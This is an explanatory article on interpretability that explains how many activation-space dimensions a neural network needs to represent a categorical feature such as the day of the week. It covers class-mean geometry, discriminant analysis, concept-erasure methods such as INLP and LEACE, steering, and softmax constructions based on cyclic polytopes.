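# How many dimensions a neural network needs to represent a categorical feature

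## What is a categorical feature, and what does its dimension mean?

A categorical feature is a property that takes exactly one of several discrete values. Examples are the day of the week that a sentence mentions, which has seven possible values, and the class of an animal (mammal, bird, reptile, fish). A neural network that handles such a property must encode its value in the numbers it computes between input and output. These numbers are coordinates in a high-dimensional space, where each value of the category has its own location. Together, the locations form a shape that may be a line or may extend in a new direction for almost every value. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks from their internal numbers, count the dimensions of these shapes, but they do not always count the same thing.

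### Activation vectors and class means

A network processes its input in layers. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and every layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. The network's design fixes the length of this list, d. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has d = 768, and larger models have a d of several thousand. An activation vector is also a point in a d-dimensional space, called activation space.

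A feature, by contrast, is a property of the input. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines it as a function from texts to numbers, so a text can have positive sentiment or be about dogs whether or not any model represents that fact. Under this definition, a categorical feature with k values is equivalent to k yes-or-no functions, exactly one of which equals 1 for any given text. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) adds the causal condition that the text so far determines the category's value and that this value affects what the model writes next.

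To locate Tuesday in a network's activation space, a researcher collects many inputs that share the value Tuesday, records the activation vector for each, and averages the vectors. This average is the class mean for Tuesday, and the days of the week have k = 7 class means. Averaging reduces the effect of whatever else the inputs contain. Individual activation vectors still scatter around their class mean, often widely, so the dimension of the seven means differs from the dimension of the full set of activation vectors.

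The means also depend on where the researcher reads the activations. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) reads the activation vector just before the word of interest, at the end of an unfinished sentence such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is". *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reads it on the day word itself, in prompts that ask what day comes two days after Monday. The two procedures may not find the same figure. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim about a representation is well defined only if it names the model, the location in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset, and the same holds for a dimension count.

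### Spans, hulls and simplices

The affine hull of two class means, such as Monday and Tuesday, is the smallest flat space that contains both. This is the line through them, which has one dimension. Their convex hull is the segment between them. Their linear span is the smallest flat space that contains both points and the origin, the point where all d numbers are zero. The span is a plane unless the line passes through the origin.

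If we add a point for Wednesday off that line, the affine hull becomes a plane, the convex hull becomes a triangle, and the span usually has three dimensions. If we then add Thursday off that plane, the affine hull has three dimensions, the convex hull is a tetrahedron, and the span usually has four dimensions. Segments, triangles and tetrahedra are all simplices. A simplex with k corners has k − 1 dimensions, and it is regular if all its corners are equally far apart.

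All three constructions are sets of weighted sums a₁p₁ + … + aₖpₖ of the points p₁ to pₖ, and they differ only in the weights they allow. The linear span allows any weights. The affine hull requires the weights to add up to 1, and the convex hull also requires that none is negative.

For example, the affine hull of the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is the plane where the three coordinates sum to 1. This plane is two-dimensional but doesn't contain the origin, so the linear span of the points is the whole three-dimensional space. If we subtract the average of the points, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), from each of them, their linear span and affine hull become the same two-dimensional plane through the origin.

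The subtracted vector is called the offset. An affine subspace with r dimensions consists of all points Lq + b, where the columns of L are r perpendicular unit vectors, q is any vector of r coordinates, and b is the offset. For the days of the week, b captures what the seven class means have in common, such as the fact that a day is being discussed, and the directions in L capture which day it is. The number of dimensions that separate the days is therefore the dimension of the affine hull of the class means.

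*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. Another advantage of the exact number of dimensions that centred activation vectors (with their average subtracted) span is that it stays the same under any shift, rotation, stretch or shear that can be undone. A circle stretched into an ellipse, for example, still has two dimensions. Stretching does change measures that weight each dimension by how much the data vary along it.

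### Readouts and the linear hypothesis

A linear readout is a weighted sum of the d activations, usually plus a constant. It can be written as w·h + c, where h is the activation vector and w is the vector of weights. Layers typically begin by computing sums of this kind, so the next layer can recover in one step anything that a linear readout can. A linear probe is a linear readout that a researcher trains to predict a feature. To predict the day of the week, a researcher would train seven probes, one for each day, and choose the day with the highest score.

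A probe's accuracy depends on how the researcher defines the feature. Lee and colleagues cite the case of a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to distinguish the current player's stones from the opponent's reached 99% accuracy, but linear probes trained to distinguish white stones from black reached only 62 to 75%. The lower result alone could have been mistaken for evidence that the network does not store the board linearly.

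The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode features as directions, or more generally as subspaces, of activation space, and that an activation vector is a sum with one term for each feature present. In some versions of the hypothesis, but not all, every feature has a single direction, which is awkward for categories with many values.

A feature direction is the vector along which activations move when a feature appears. It can differ from the vector of weights that reads the feature out. Garg and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which the feature "cat" moves activations along (½, √3/2) and the feature "happy" moves them along (1, 0), 60 degrees away. A readout with weights (0, 2/√3) recovers "cat" exactly because it is perpendicular to "happy", but it points 30 degrees away from the "cat" direction. Software stores both kinds of vector as lists of d numbers,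 and Yao and colleagues criticize researchers for routinely treating them as interchangeable. So even when a category needs only one dimension, "its direction" may mean either the feature direction or the readout weights.

### Three questions in one word

Someone who asks how many dimensions the day of the week has in a model may mean the number of dimensions that the class means *span*. This is the dimension of their affine hull, which is at most k − 1 for k classes, or six for the days. One can compute it from recorded activations without knowing what the network does with them.

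The question may instead be how many dimensions a given use *needs*, meaning the smallest number in which seven values could be arranged so that some procedure still works. That number is a mathematical property of the procedure and doesn't depend on any trained model.

Or it may concern the dimensions that the model *relies on*, meaning those whose contents the later layers turn into output. Recorded activations alone are not enough to identify these dimensions, so one has to change the activations and observe how the output changes.

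The day of the week is a categorical feature with seven values, but the number of dimensions its class means span depends on how they are arranged. They span one dimension if they are equally spaced along a line from Monday to Sunday, two if they are equally spaced around a circle, and six if they are the corners of a regular simplex. The seven values are distinct in all three arrangements.

The number of dimensions needed depends on how the feature will be used. If any rule may be used to tell the days apart, one dimension is enough, because each day can have its own position on a line. A line is not enough if a linear readout must exceed a threshold on Wednesday and on no other day. Any weighted score for Wednesday lies between the scores for Tuesday and Thursday, so one of these will pass the threshold whenever Wednesday does. Spacing the days evenly around a circle solves this. If the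 circle has radius 1, a readout that points at Wednesday gives 1 for Wednesday, about 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and less for the rest, so a threshold of 0.8 isolates Wednesday. But a circle is not enough if every day must have a readout that returns exactly 1 for that day and exactly 0 for the other six. In that case the seven means have to form a simplex, though not necessarily a regular one.

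Two of these figures appear in trained networks. Engels and colleagues found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, a larger language model. The simplex is typical of classifiers, networks that only assign each input to one of k classes. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) recounts that the activation vectors just before a classifier's output converge during training to the corners of a regular simplex, provided that k is at most d + 1. *On the emergence of simplex symmetry in the final and penultimate layers* (2020) derives the same figure for an idealised classifier that can place its activation vectors anywhere within a fixed distance of the origin. In the best arrangement, all the vectors for a class lie at a single point, and the points for the different classes are the corners of a regular simplex centred on the origin.

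Experiments by Engels and colleagues show one way to test which dimensions a model relies on. They gave 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is" to Mistral 7B, which solved 31, and Llama 3 8B, which solved 29. They found the five directions along which the activation vectors at the day word varied most, and within the space of those directions they fitted a plane in which the seven days fall near a circle. Then they moved the activation vector to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the problems. In the early layers, this shifted the model's output towards the answer for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a problem with that day.

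So two dimensions are enough to represent the day in this task, even if the class means span more. It is less clear whether the model ignores the remaining dimensions in an ordinary run. Engels and colleagues set them to their average values because they suspected that backup copies of the day might interfere. Intervening on the circle also usually worked better than swapping all five directions, but that swap left the rest of the original activation vector in place, so the result is not evidence that five dimensions contain less information than two.

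### Why the count matters

The question of dimension rarely arises for a feature with two values, because two class means determine a line, and a single direction is often enough to control a yes-or-no behaviour such as whether a model refuses a request. But if a feature has seven values, a wrong guess about its dimension can invalidate an experiment.

A probe can fail because it looks at too few dimensions. If the days of the week lie in order along one dimension, a probe restricted to that dimension cannot separate Wednesday from the other days, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model does not represent Wednesday.

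Erasing a feature means removing it from the activations, for example to check whether the model can do without it. Suppose a researcher deletes the direction that points from the centre of the figure to Wednesday. If the days lie on a line, this is the only direction, so all seven means land on the same point. If they lie on a circle, the means flatten onto a line in seven different positions, and a rule based on those positions can still identify every day. If they form a regular simplex, Wednesday lands at the centre of the other six, where no linear readout can isolate it, but the other six still form a regular simplex in five dimensions. A model that still performs well after such a deletion may be using what remains of the feature.

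Steering, which changes activations during a run to change the output, depends on the same geometry. On a line, the vector that takes Monday to Tuesday also takes Thursday to Friday. On the circle, the step from each day to the next turns by about 51 degrees, so the step from Monday to Tuesday points almost opposite to the step from Thursday to Friday. On a regular simplex, the two steps are perpendicular, so adding the first to Thursday does not move it toward Friday.

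Appapogu and colleagues measured how much a richer geometry than a single direction helps when representing the days of the week. They drew random points from a candidate representation, pulled the model's activations towards them, and scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for whether it mentioned days, how many different days it covered, how fluent it was and whether it still followed the prompt. Across four language models, single directions scored between 0.55 and 1.39, and affine subspaces between 1.70 and 1.84.

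Much of the gap between the single directions and the affine subspaces came from the offset, which the single directions lacked. In Gemma-3-1B, the smallest of the four models, scores averaged over six categories were 1.59 for the best affine subspace, 1.39 for points scattered in every direction around the mean, with no subspace, and 1.04 for the better single direction. The scattered points did much worse in the other three models, so the subspace's directions do matter, but adding more of them made little difference. The scores of the affine subspaces stayed roughly level as their dimension rose. The test also checks only for days in general, so a method could score well without being able to produce a particular day, such as Wednesday, on request.

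## Why do the averages of k values never span more than k − 1 dimensions?

Suppose we have seven class means, m₁ for Monday to m₇ for Sunday. We can get from Monday's mean to any other by adding a difference, such as m₂ − m₁ for Tuesday or m₃ − m₁ for Wednesday. There are six of these differences, and six vectors can't span more than six dimensions, however large d is. Steps between other pairs of days add no dimensions because they are combinations of these six. For example, the step from Tuesday to Wednesday is (m₃ − m₁) − (m₂ − m₁).

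The same argument covers the whole affine hull. A point in the hull is a weighted sum a₁m₁ + … + aₖmₖ whose weights add up to 1. If we write a₁ as 1 − a₂ − … − aₖ and rearrange, the sum becomes

m₁ + a₂(m₂ − m₁) + … + aₖ(mₖ − m₁).

So every point in the hull is m₁ plus some combination of k − 1 differences. The dimension of the hull is the largest number of those differences that are linearly independent, which is at most k − 1. It also can't exceed d, but for most categories k is far smaller than d.

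The means span the full k − 1 dimensions when all k − 1 differences are linearly independent. Such means are affinely independent and form the corners of a simplex, which need not be regular. Equivalently, no mean lies in the affine hull of the others, so each additional value adds a new direction.

Four means at the corners of a square do not meet this condition. If the corners are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the differences from the first corner are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third difference is the sum of the first two, so the means span two dimensions instead of three. If the means for the seven days of the week lie on a circle, they span two dimensions out of a possible six.

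Even a small change in the means can remove these shortfalls. If one corner of the square moves slightly out of the plane, the four means span three dimensions. Averages over a finite sample of texts always contain small errors of this kind, so measured class means nearly always span exactly k − 1 dimensions. Estimating how many of those dimensions are more than noise is a separate statistical problem.

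### The offset and the labels

The offset can give the linear span one dimension more than the affine hull. For example, suppose three class means in a four-dimensional activation space are (1, 0, 2, 1), (3, 0, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 2, 1). The differences from the first mean are (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0), so the affine hull is the plane of all points (x, y, 2, 1), which has k − 1 = 2 dimensions.

The linear span of the same three means has three dimensions, because a combination of them is zero only if all the weights are zero. The second coordinate is zero only if the third mean has weight zero. The third coordinate is then zero only if the other two weights sum to zero, and in that case the first coordinate is zero only if both weights are zero. The extra dimension comes from the last two coordinates, (2, 1), which are the same for all three values and carry no information about which value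 is present.

Subtracting the average of the means, (5/3, 2/3, 2, 1), removes this shared part and leaves a linear span of two dimensions.

A method that skips this subtraction has a bound of k instead of k − 1. *Density-Matrix Spectral Embeddings for Categorical Data* (Bosch-Romeu, Falcó and Rodríguez-Gallego, 2026) summarizes survey answers with one profile per class and proves that the matrix built from the k profiles has rank at most k, meaning that its columns span at most k dimensions. The paper adds that centring the profiles by subtracting their average lowers the bound to k − 1.

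The proof applies to any labels, even meaningless ones. Suppose a researcher rolls a die for each of 6,000 texts and averages the activation vectors for each number rolled. The six averages will be close together but not identical, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions they will almost certainly span all five dimensions that the bound allows. Finding that the averages span k − 1 dimensions is therefore not evidence that a model represents a category, which is why experiments on language models compare real categories with random ones.

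The sizes of the differences between averages are more informative than the number of differences. With random labels, the typical distance between two averages shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number n of texts per label grows. If the model separates two values, the distance between their averages approaches a fixed nonzero length.

### Linear discriminant analysis

Statisticians encountered this bound in linear discriminant analysis long before anyone recorded a language model's activations. The method finds the directions that best separate labelled groups of data. Ronald Fisher developed it for two groups in 1936, and C. R. Rao later extended it to more.

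The method uses two matrices. Let pⱼ be the share of the data in class j, and let m be the average of all the data. The between-class scatter matrix is

S_B = p₁(m₁ − m)(m₁ − m)ᵀ + … + pₖ(mₖ − m)(mₖ − m)ᵀ,

and it describes how widely the class means are spread in each direction. The within-class matrix S_W describes how widely individual data points scatter around their own class mean. For a direction w, the ratio wᵀS_Bw / wᵀS_Ww compares the two kinds of spread. The first discriminant direction makes this ratio as large as possible, and each later one does the same while staying uncorrelated with those before it.

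The deviations m₁ − m to mₖ − m can't all be independent, because their weighted sum p₁(m₁ − m) + … + pₖ(mₖ − m) is zero. They span at most k − 1 dimensions, so S_B has rank at most k − 1. In any direction perpendicular to all the deviations, the class means coincide and the ratio is zero. Fisher's problem therefore has at most k − 1 solutions, a limit also given in lecture slides from Chalmers, a Swedish technical university. This allows at most six directions for the days of the week and one for a yes-or-no feature.

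This reduction keeps all the information useful for telling the classes apart, even though the data fill many more than k − 1 dimensions, if every class has a normal distribution with the same covariance. This means that the clouds around the class means all have the same size, shape and orientation. *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, in the scikit-learn software manual, explains why. Rescaling the space can make all the clouds round. If the classes are equally common, the best guess for a new data point is then the class with the nearest mean.

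By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the point to a class mean is the squared distance from the point to the affine hull of the means, plus the squared distance from the point's projection onto the hull to that class mean. The first term is the same for every class, so it does not affect which mean is nearest. The k − 1 coordinates within the hull are therefore enough to find the nearest mean.

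The argument fails when classes have different covariances, because coordinates outside the hull can then help tell the classes apart. If vectors for Monday scatter widely in some direction and vectors for Tuesday barely vary in it, a value far from the mean in that direction is evidence for Monday, even though both days have the same mean there. Quadratic discriminant analysis, which scikit-learn describes alongside the linear method, lets each class have its own covariance, and the boundaries between classes become curved.

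### How much must one delete to erase a category?

Research on erasing features, known as concept erasure, at first seemed to contradict the bound. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the property, then removes from every activation vector the components along the classifier's weights, which makes that classifier useless. It repeats both steps with a new classifier each time, until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common value.

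Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of INLP to GloVe vectors, which represent single words as lists of numbers. This reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at separating words with male associations from words with female ones from 100% to 49.3%. To remove gender from biographies processed by BERT, an early language model, they used 300 classifiers. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions, although the averages of two classes span only one dimension.

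The two counts differ because INLP deletes readout weights, which need not point along the difference between the means. In Garg and colleagues' example, "cat" moves activations along (½, √3/2), "happy" moves them along (1, 0), and the readout for "cat" points along (0, 1). If the two features occur independently and the first round of INLP finds this readout, deleting the vertical component halves the length of the "cat" direction. Inputs with and without "cat" still have different means, so a second classifier can do better than chance. Deleting that classifier's direction removes the rest of the plane, including "happy".

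If we delete the component along the "cat" direction instead, the two means become equal in one step, and "happy" keeps 87% of its length. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) tested this kind of deletion on word vectors. A single projection along the difference between the gender means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours less. However, INLP scored better on a separate test for stereotyped associations between words.

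*LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) shows how many dimensions a linear edit has to remove for any k. Its central theorem is that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all k class means are equal. The theorem applies to predictors scored with a convex loss, meaning a penalty function that curves upward or is straight. Most linear probes are trained with such a loss.

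One half of the proof shows that if all the class means are equal, no predictor can beat a constant guess. With a convex loss, a predictor's average penalty over a class is at least its penalty on the class mean. If the means are equal, the predictor gives the same output for each of them, so always guessing that output does at least as well. The other half shows that if a constant guess is the best possible under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, then the means must be equal.

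An edit therefore has to move all the class means to a single point to erase a category from linear predictors. Belrose and colleagues express this using the cross-covariance matrix between the activations and one-hot labels, which are lists of k numbers with a 1 for the value present and 0 elsewhere. Column j of this matrix is pⱼ(mⱼ − m), the deviation used in discriminant analysis multiplied by the value's frequency. The columns add up to zero, so the matrix has rank at most k − 1, and this rank equals the dimension of the affine hull of the class means. An edit of the form Px + b succeeds if and only if P maps every column to zero. It must delete at least as many dimensions as the rank, and there is always an edit that deletes exactly that many.

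Many edits meet this condition, but LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) changes the activations least on average. It subtracts the mean, rescales the space so that the data vary equally in all directions, and finds the part of each vector that lies in the subspace correlated with the labels. It then undoes the rescaling of that part and subtracts it from the original vector.

Belrose and colleagues illustrate the gain with four equally likely points. A feature is +1 at (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and −1 at (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so they differ only in the second coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero erases the feature, with an average squared change of 2. But the second coordinate always equals the first plus the feature's value, so replacing it with a copy of the first also makes the means equal, with an average squared change of only 1. Both edits reduce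 the data to one dimension, but the second keeps more of the original layout.

The two methods differ most in how many dimensions they remove when a category has many values. Belrose and colleagues used both to try to erase part of speech, which had 18 values such as noun and verb, from BERT's activations. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 of BERT's 768, and a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than by guessing the most common tag.

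The choice of method also changed where BERT appeared to use part of speech. When the researchers erased it from one layer at a time, LEACE did little damage to BERT's word predictions before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, but it also removed hundreds of dimensions, so that damage is hard to attribute to the loss of part of speech.

They then applied LEACE to every layer of larger language models and measured prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. LLaMA 7B's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while deleting random subspaces of the same dimension left it at 0.69. So the small subspace that separates the class means matters far more than its size would suggest. The result for Pythia 12B calls for more caution, because its loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting tokens by their overall frequencies.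 This suggests that the edits disrupted more than the model's knowledge of grammar.

Later work has kept both approaches. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) classifies LEACE and SPLINCE as covariance-based methods, and INLP and RLACE as prediction-based methods. SPLINCE meets the same condition as LEACE but also preserves the covariance between the activations and a task the researcher wants to keep. *LEACE* treats RLACE, which trains an eraser of limited rank against a linear predictor, as a close competitor.

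*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds the bound into its definitions by giving a concept with k values a subspace of k − 1 dimensions. For verb number (singular or plural), they used LEACE to find a single dimension that held a large share of what the model encoded about it. They could control whether two language models wrote singular or plural verbs by changing activations along one dimension, but the same approach did not work for grammatical gender in French.

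They also describe a case in which the difference between class means is misleading. If a text uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, and a model stores the verb on a horizontal axis and its number on a vertical one, the singular and plural means differ on both axes. They still span only one dimension, but the line between them is slanted and mixes number with the choice of verb. Correlated properties, however many there are, can tilt the line in this way without adding a dimension. Deleting only the vertical axis would remove the model's own encoding of number, but one could still infer number from the verb.

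### Features that the means miss

The bound applies to class means, but a network can represent a feature even when its class means are identical. Suppose a feature has two values, A and B. The activation vector is (1, 0) or (−1, 0) with equal probability when A is present, and (0, 1) or (0, −1) with equal probability when B is present. Both class means are (0, 0), so their affine hull is a single point, which has zero dimensions.

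Every method in this section that relies on the means finds nothing here. The between-class scatter matrix is zero, so discriminant analysis finds no direction. The cross-covariance is also zero, so LEACE leaves the activations unchanged. A linear probe trained by logistic regression learns all-zero weights and gives A and B equal probability for every input.

A nonlinear decoder, however, can recover the feature without error by checking which coordinate is larger in absolute value. A network can do this with four hidden units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Two units receive x and −x, and their outputs sum to |x|. The other two receive y and −y, and their outputs sum to |y|. The difference |x| − |y| is 1 for A and −1 for B. The average outputs of the four units are (½, ½, 0, 0) for A and (0, 0, ½, ½) for B, so the class means, which spanned zero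 dimensions in the previous layer, span one dimension in this one.

Even a linear readout can do better than guessing in this example. Answering A whenever the first coordinate exceeds ½ is right for three of the four positions, while guessing would be right for two. This doesn't contradict the theorem in *LEACE*, which is about convex losses, because the number of errors is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, which measures how often a random member of one class outscores a random member of the other. If A's scores are −2, 1 and 1 with equal probability and B's score is always 0, both classes average zero, but A outscores B two thirds of the time.

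Something similar happened with real word vectors. After the 35 rounds of INLP that brought linear accuracy down to 49.3%, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small network with one hidden layer on the same vectors, and it recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance. How much of a feature can be recovered after linear erasure therefore depends on the method used to recover it, and the later layers of a language model are nonlinear.

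Finer labels can reveal a hidden feature. If we treat the four positions in the example as four separate values, their means are the corners of a square and span two dimensions. When we merge values, the new class mean is a weighted average of the old ones, so it lies in their affine hull. Merging therefore never adds a dimension, but here merging four values into two removes both. A researcher who finds that the means for A and B coincide can look for clusters within each class, give each cluster its own label, and count the dimensions that the new means span.

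## How few dimensions can k values fit into?

The class means of k values span at most k − 1 dimensions, but many uses of a category need far fewer. The table gives the smallest number of dimensions needed for each of nine tasks. These numbers hold when k is at least 3, the points can lie anywhere, and there is no noise.

| Task | Fewest dimensions | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the value with any number of thresholds | 1 | Put value j at x = j and set thresholds halfway between neighbours |
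| Give the right value the highest linear score, with a constant in each score | 1 | The scores 2jx − j² are highest for the j nearest to x |
| The same without constants | 2 | On a line only two values can ever win; on a circle every value can |
| Separate each value from all the others with one hyperplane | 2 | On a line the middle values lie between others; on a circle one cut removes any point |
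| Separate every possible group of values from the rest | k − 1 | Radon's theorem rules out fewer; a simplex allows every group |
| Keep all values exactly equally far apart | k − 1 | Equal distances make the k − 1 differences linearly independent |
| Give equal probability to any m values and almost none to the rest (m < k) | the smaller of 2m and k − 1 | Radon's theorem rules out fewer; a cyclic polytope or a simplex achieves it |
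| Produce every probability distribution over the values | k − 1 | A distribution has k − 1 log ratios that vary independently |
| Keep every cosine between two values below a fixed limit between 0 and 1 | order of log k | The number of separate caps that fit on a sphere grows exponentially with the dimension |

### From a line to a circle

A hyperplane is the flat boundary where a linear readout equals its threshold. It is a point on a line, a straight line in a plane, and a plane in three dimensions. If Monday to Sunday are placed at x = 1 to x = 7, Wednesday is the only day between the hyperplanes at 2.5 and 3.5. A rule that can combine several thresholds can therefore identify the day from one dimension.

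One dimension is also enough to pick a winner from seven linear scores if each score has its own constant. Suppose day j has the score 2jx − j². This equals x² − (x − j)², and x² is the same for every day, so the day nearest to x has the highest score. On Wednesday, where x = 3, the scores for Monday to Sunday are 5, 8, 9, 8, 5, 0 and −7. On Thursday, where x = 4, Wednesday's score, 6x − 9, rises to 15, but Thursday's is 16.

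Without constants, the scores on a line are w₁x, …, wₖx. The largest weight gives the highest score when x is positive, and the smallest weight gives it when x is negative, so only two values can ever score highest. Placing the values on a circle of radius 1 removes this limit. If each readout points at its own value, as in the earlier example with Wednesday, the value present scores 1 and every other value scores less.

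A constant works like an extra dimension in which every activation vector has the coordinate 1. For example, the scores 2jx − j² can be written without constants in two dimensions, with activation vector (x, 1) and weights (2j, −j²). Constants can therefore reduce the number of dimensions needed by at most one in any task that compares linear scores.

A single hyperplane can separate a value from all the others exactly when its point lies outside the convex hull of the other points. Every value can be separated this way only if the points are in convex position, meaning that each is a corner of the hull of the whole set. A single threshold can therefore isolate Wednesday when the days lie on a circle, but not when they lie on a line.

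### Separating groups

If the days of the week are placed in order around a circle, a straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other five days, but not Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday from the other four. Straight lines can make 21 of the 63 possible divisions of the seven points into two groups. If no hyperplane in r dimensions passes through more than r of the points, hyperplanes can make 41 of these divisions in three dimensions, 56 in four, 62 in five and all 63 in six.

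Radon's theorem (1921) explains why six dimensions are necessary. Any r + 2 points in r dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. The proof assigns each point a weight so that the weights sum to zero and the weighted sum of the points is also zero. These conditions are r + 1 linear equations in r + 2 unknowns, so they have a solution in which not all the weights are zero. Moving the terms with negative weights to the other side gives a weighted sum of one group equal to a weighted sum of the other, with the same total weight on both sides. Dividing by that total gives a point in both hulls.

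No hyperplane can separate those two groups, because the shared point would have to be on both sides of it. So if every grouping is separable, k is at most r + 1. A simplex reaches this limit. The k − 1 differences between one corner and the others are linearly independent, so a linear readout with a constant can give the corners any k scores, such as 1 for one group and 0 for the rest. The same theorem applies to groupings that cut across two features, such as exclusive-or.

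Keeping k points at exactly equal distances from each other also requires k − 1 dimensions. Let every distance be s, and let v₁ to vₖ₋₁ be the steps from the last point to the others. Each step has length s, and the dot product of any two is s²/2, because their difference also has length s. Suppose a combination a₁v₁ + … + aₖ₋₁vₖ₋₁ is zero, and let A be the sum of its weights. Taking the dot product with vⱼ and dividing by s²/2 gives aⱼ + A = 0 for every j. Adding up these k − 1 equations gives A + (k − 1)A = 0, so A is zero, and therefore every weight is zero. The steps are therefore linearly independent and span k − 1 dimensions.

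### Sharing probability among any m values

A language model often has to spread probability over several values. For example, Monday and Tuesday may be equally likely after "The museum is closed on". In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) worked out how many dimensions a model needs to give probability 1/m to each of any m values and almost none to the rest.

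They study the last step of a language model, which turns an activation vector h with r coordinates into probabilities. Each value j has a fixed weight vector wⱼ and receives the score wⱼ·h. The softmax function then assigns it the probability

exp(β wⱼ·h) / (exp(β w₁·h) + … + exp(β wₖ·h)),

where β is a positive number that controls how sharply the probabilities favour high scores. When β grows, any value with less than the highest score loses its share, and values that tie for the highest score divide the probability equally. The m chosen values must therefore tie exactly for first place. The activation vector can change from one input to the next, but one set of weight vectors has to serve every choice of m values.

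Geometrically, the k weight vectors are points whose convex hull is a polytope, the generalisation of polygons and polyhedra to any number of dimensions. If the chosen points all have score a and the others score less, then the hyperplane of points with score a touches the polytope at the chosen points and at no other corner, so the chosen points are the corners of a face. The model can therefore handle every choice of m values if and only if every set of m corners forms a face. Such a polytope is called m-neighbourly.

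With the seven days on a circle, the polytope is a heptagon. Only neighbouring days share an edge, so only 7 of the 21 pairs of days can tie for first place. An activation vector that points halfway between Monday and Thursday gives higher scores to Tuesday and Wednesday than to either of them. Zucchet and colleagues point out that Chang and McCallum had already described this kind of failure, in which one activation vector cannot favour several words whose weight vectors surround those of unwanted words. A third dimension does not solve the problem for seven days, because the tetrahedron, with four corners, is the only convex polyhedron in which every two corners share an edge.

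Radon's theorem shows that r must be at least 2m, unless r is at least k − 1, in which case a simplex suffices. Suppose instead that r is at most 2m − 1 and k is at least r + 2. By the theorem, some r + 2 of the weight vectors can be split into two groups so that one point is a weighted average of each group. The smaller group has at most m members, so some set of m values includes all of it but not all of the larger group. If those m values tied for the highest score, that point would have the highest score as an average of the smaller group and a lower score as an average of the larger group, which is impossible.

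To show that 2m dimensions are enough, Zucchet and colleagues use the cyclic polytope, a classical construction. Give each value j its own number tⱼ, and place its weight vector on the moment curve at

(tⱼ, tⱼ², …, tⱼ²ᵐ).

The score of a value is then a polynomial in its number, h₁t + h₂t² + … + h₂ₘt²ᵐ, whose coefficients are the coordinates of the activation vector. The polynomial −∏(t − tᵧ)², with one factor for each of the m chosen values y, selects those values because it is zero at each of them and negative at every other value. It has degree 2m, so its coefficients fit in 2m coordinates if the constant term is dropped. Dropping that term doesn't affect the softmax, because it is the same for every value. These 2m dimensions are enough whether the feature has seven values or a million, since the degree depends only on m.

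*Neighborliness of the symmetric moment curve* (Barvinok, Lee and Novik, 2011) discusses the trigonometric moment curve, which extends the circle to 2m dimensions and has the same property. For m = 1, it is the ordinary circle. For m = 2, it adds a second circle that a point travels around twice as fast, so a day at angle t sits at (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t).

In these four dimensions, Monday and Thursday can tie for first place. The product of 1 − cos(t − tᵧ) for Monday and the same expression for Thursday is zero on these two days, about 0.46 on Tuesday and Wednesday, 0.72 on Friday and Sunday, and 1.49 on Saturday. This product is a constant plus a weighted sum of the four coordinates, so an activation vector made of the negatives of those weights ranks Monday and Thursday joint first.

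Adding a constant to each value's score saves one dimension here if k is at least 2m + 1. In the polynomial construction, the coefficient of t²ᵐ is always −1, so value j can have the constant −tⱼ²ᵐ and the activation vector needs only the other 2m − 1 coordinates. For m = 1, this gives the scores 2jx − j² on a line again, up to a rescaling of x. Correspondingly, *Arbitrarily Large Neighborly Families of Congruent Symmetric Convex 3-Polytopes* notes that if we divide a space of 2m − 1 dimensions into regions according to which point on a moment curve is nearest, any m of the regions meet.

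Zucchet and colleagues use Radon's theorem in the same way to show that ranking any m values above all the others also takes 2m dimensions, even without requiring exact ties.

### When the activation vectors are slightly wrong

The cyclic polytope works only if the activation vectors are almost exact. Suppose the numbers tⱼ are 0.02 apart. If we select one value, its neighbours score only 0.0004 lower. If we select two adjacent values, the next value scores less than 0.000001 lower. A very large β can still give the selected values nearly all the probability, but it also magnifies any error in the activation vector, so they no longer share the probability equally.

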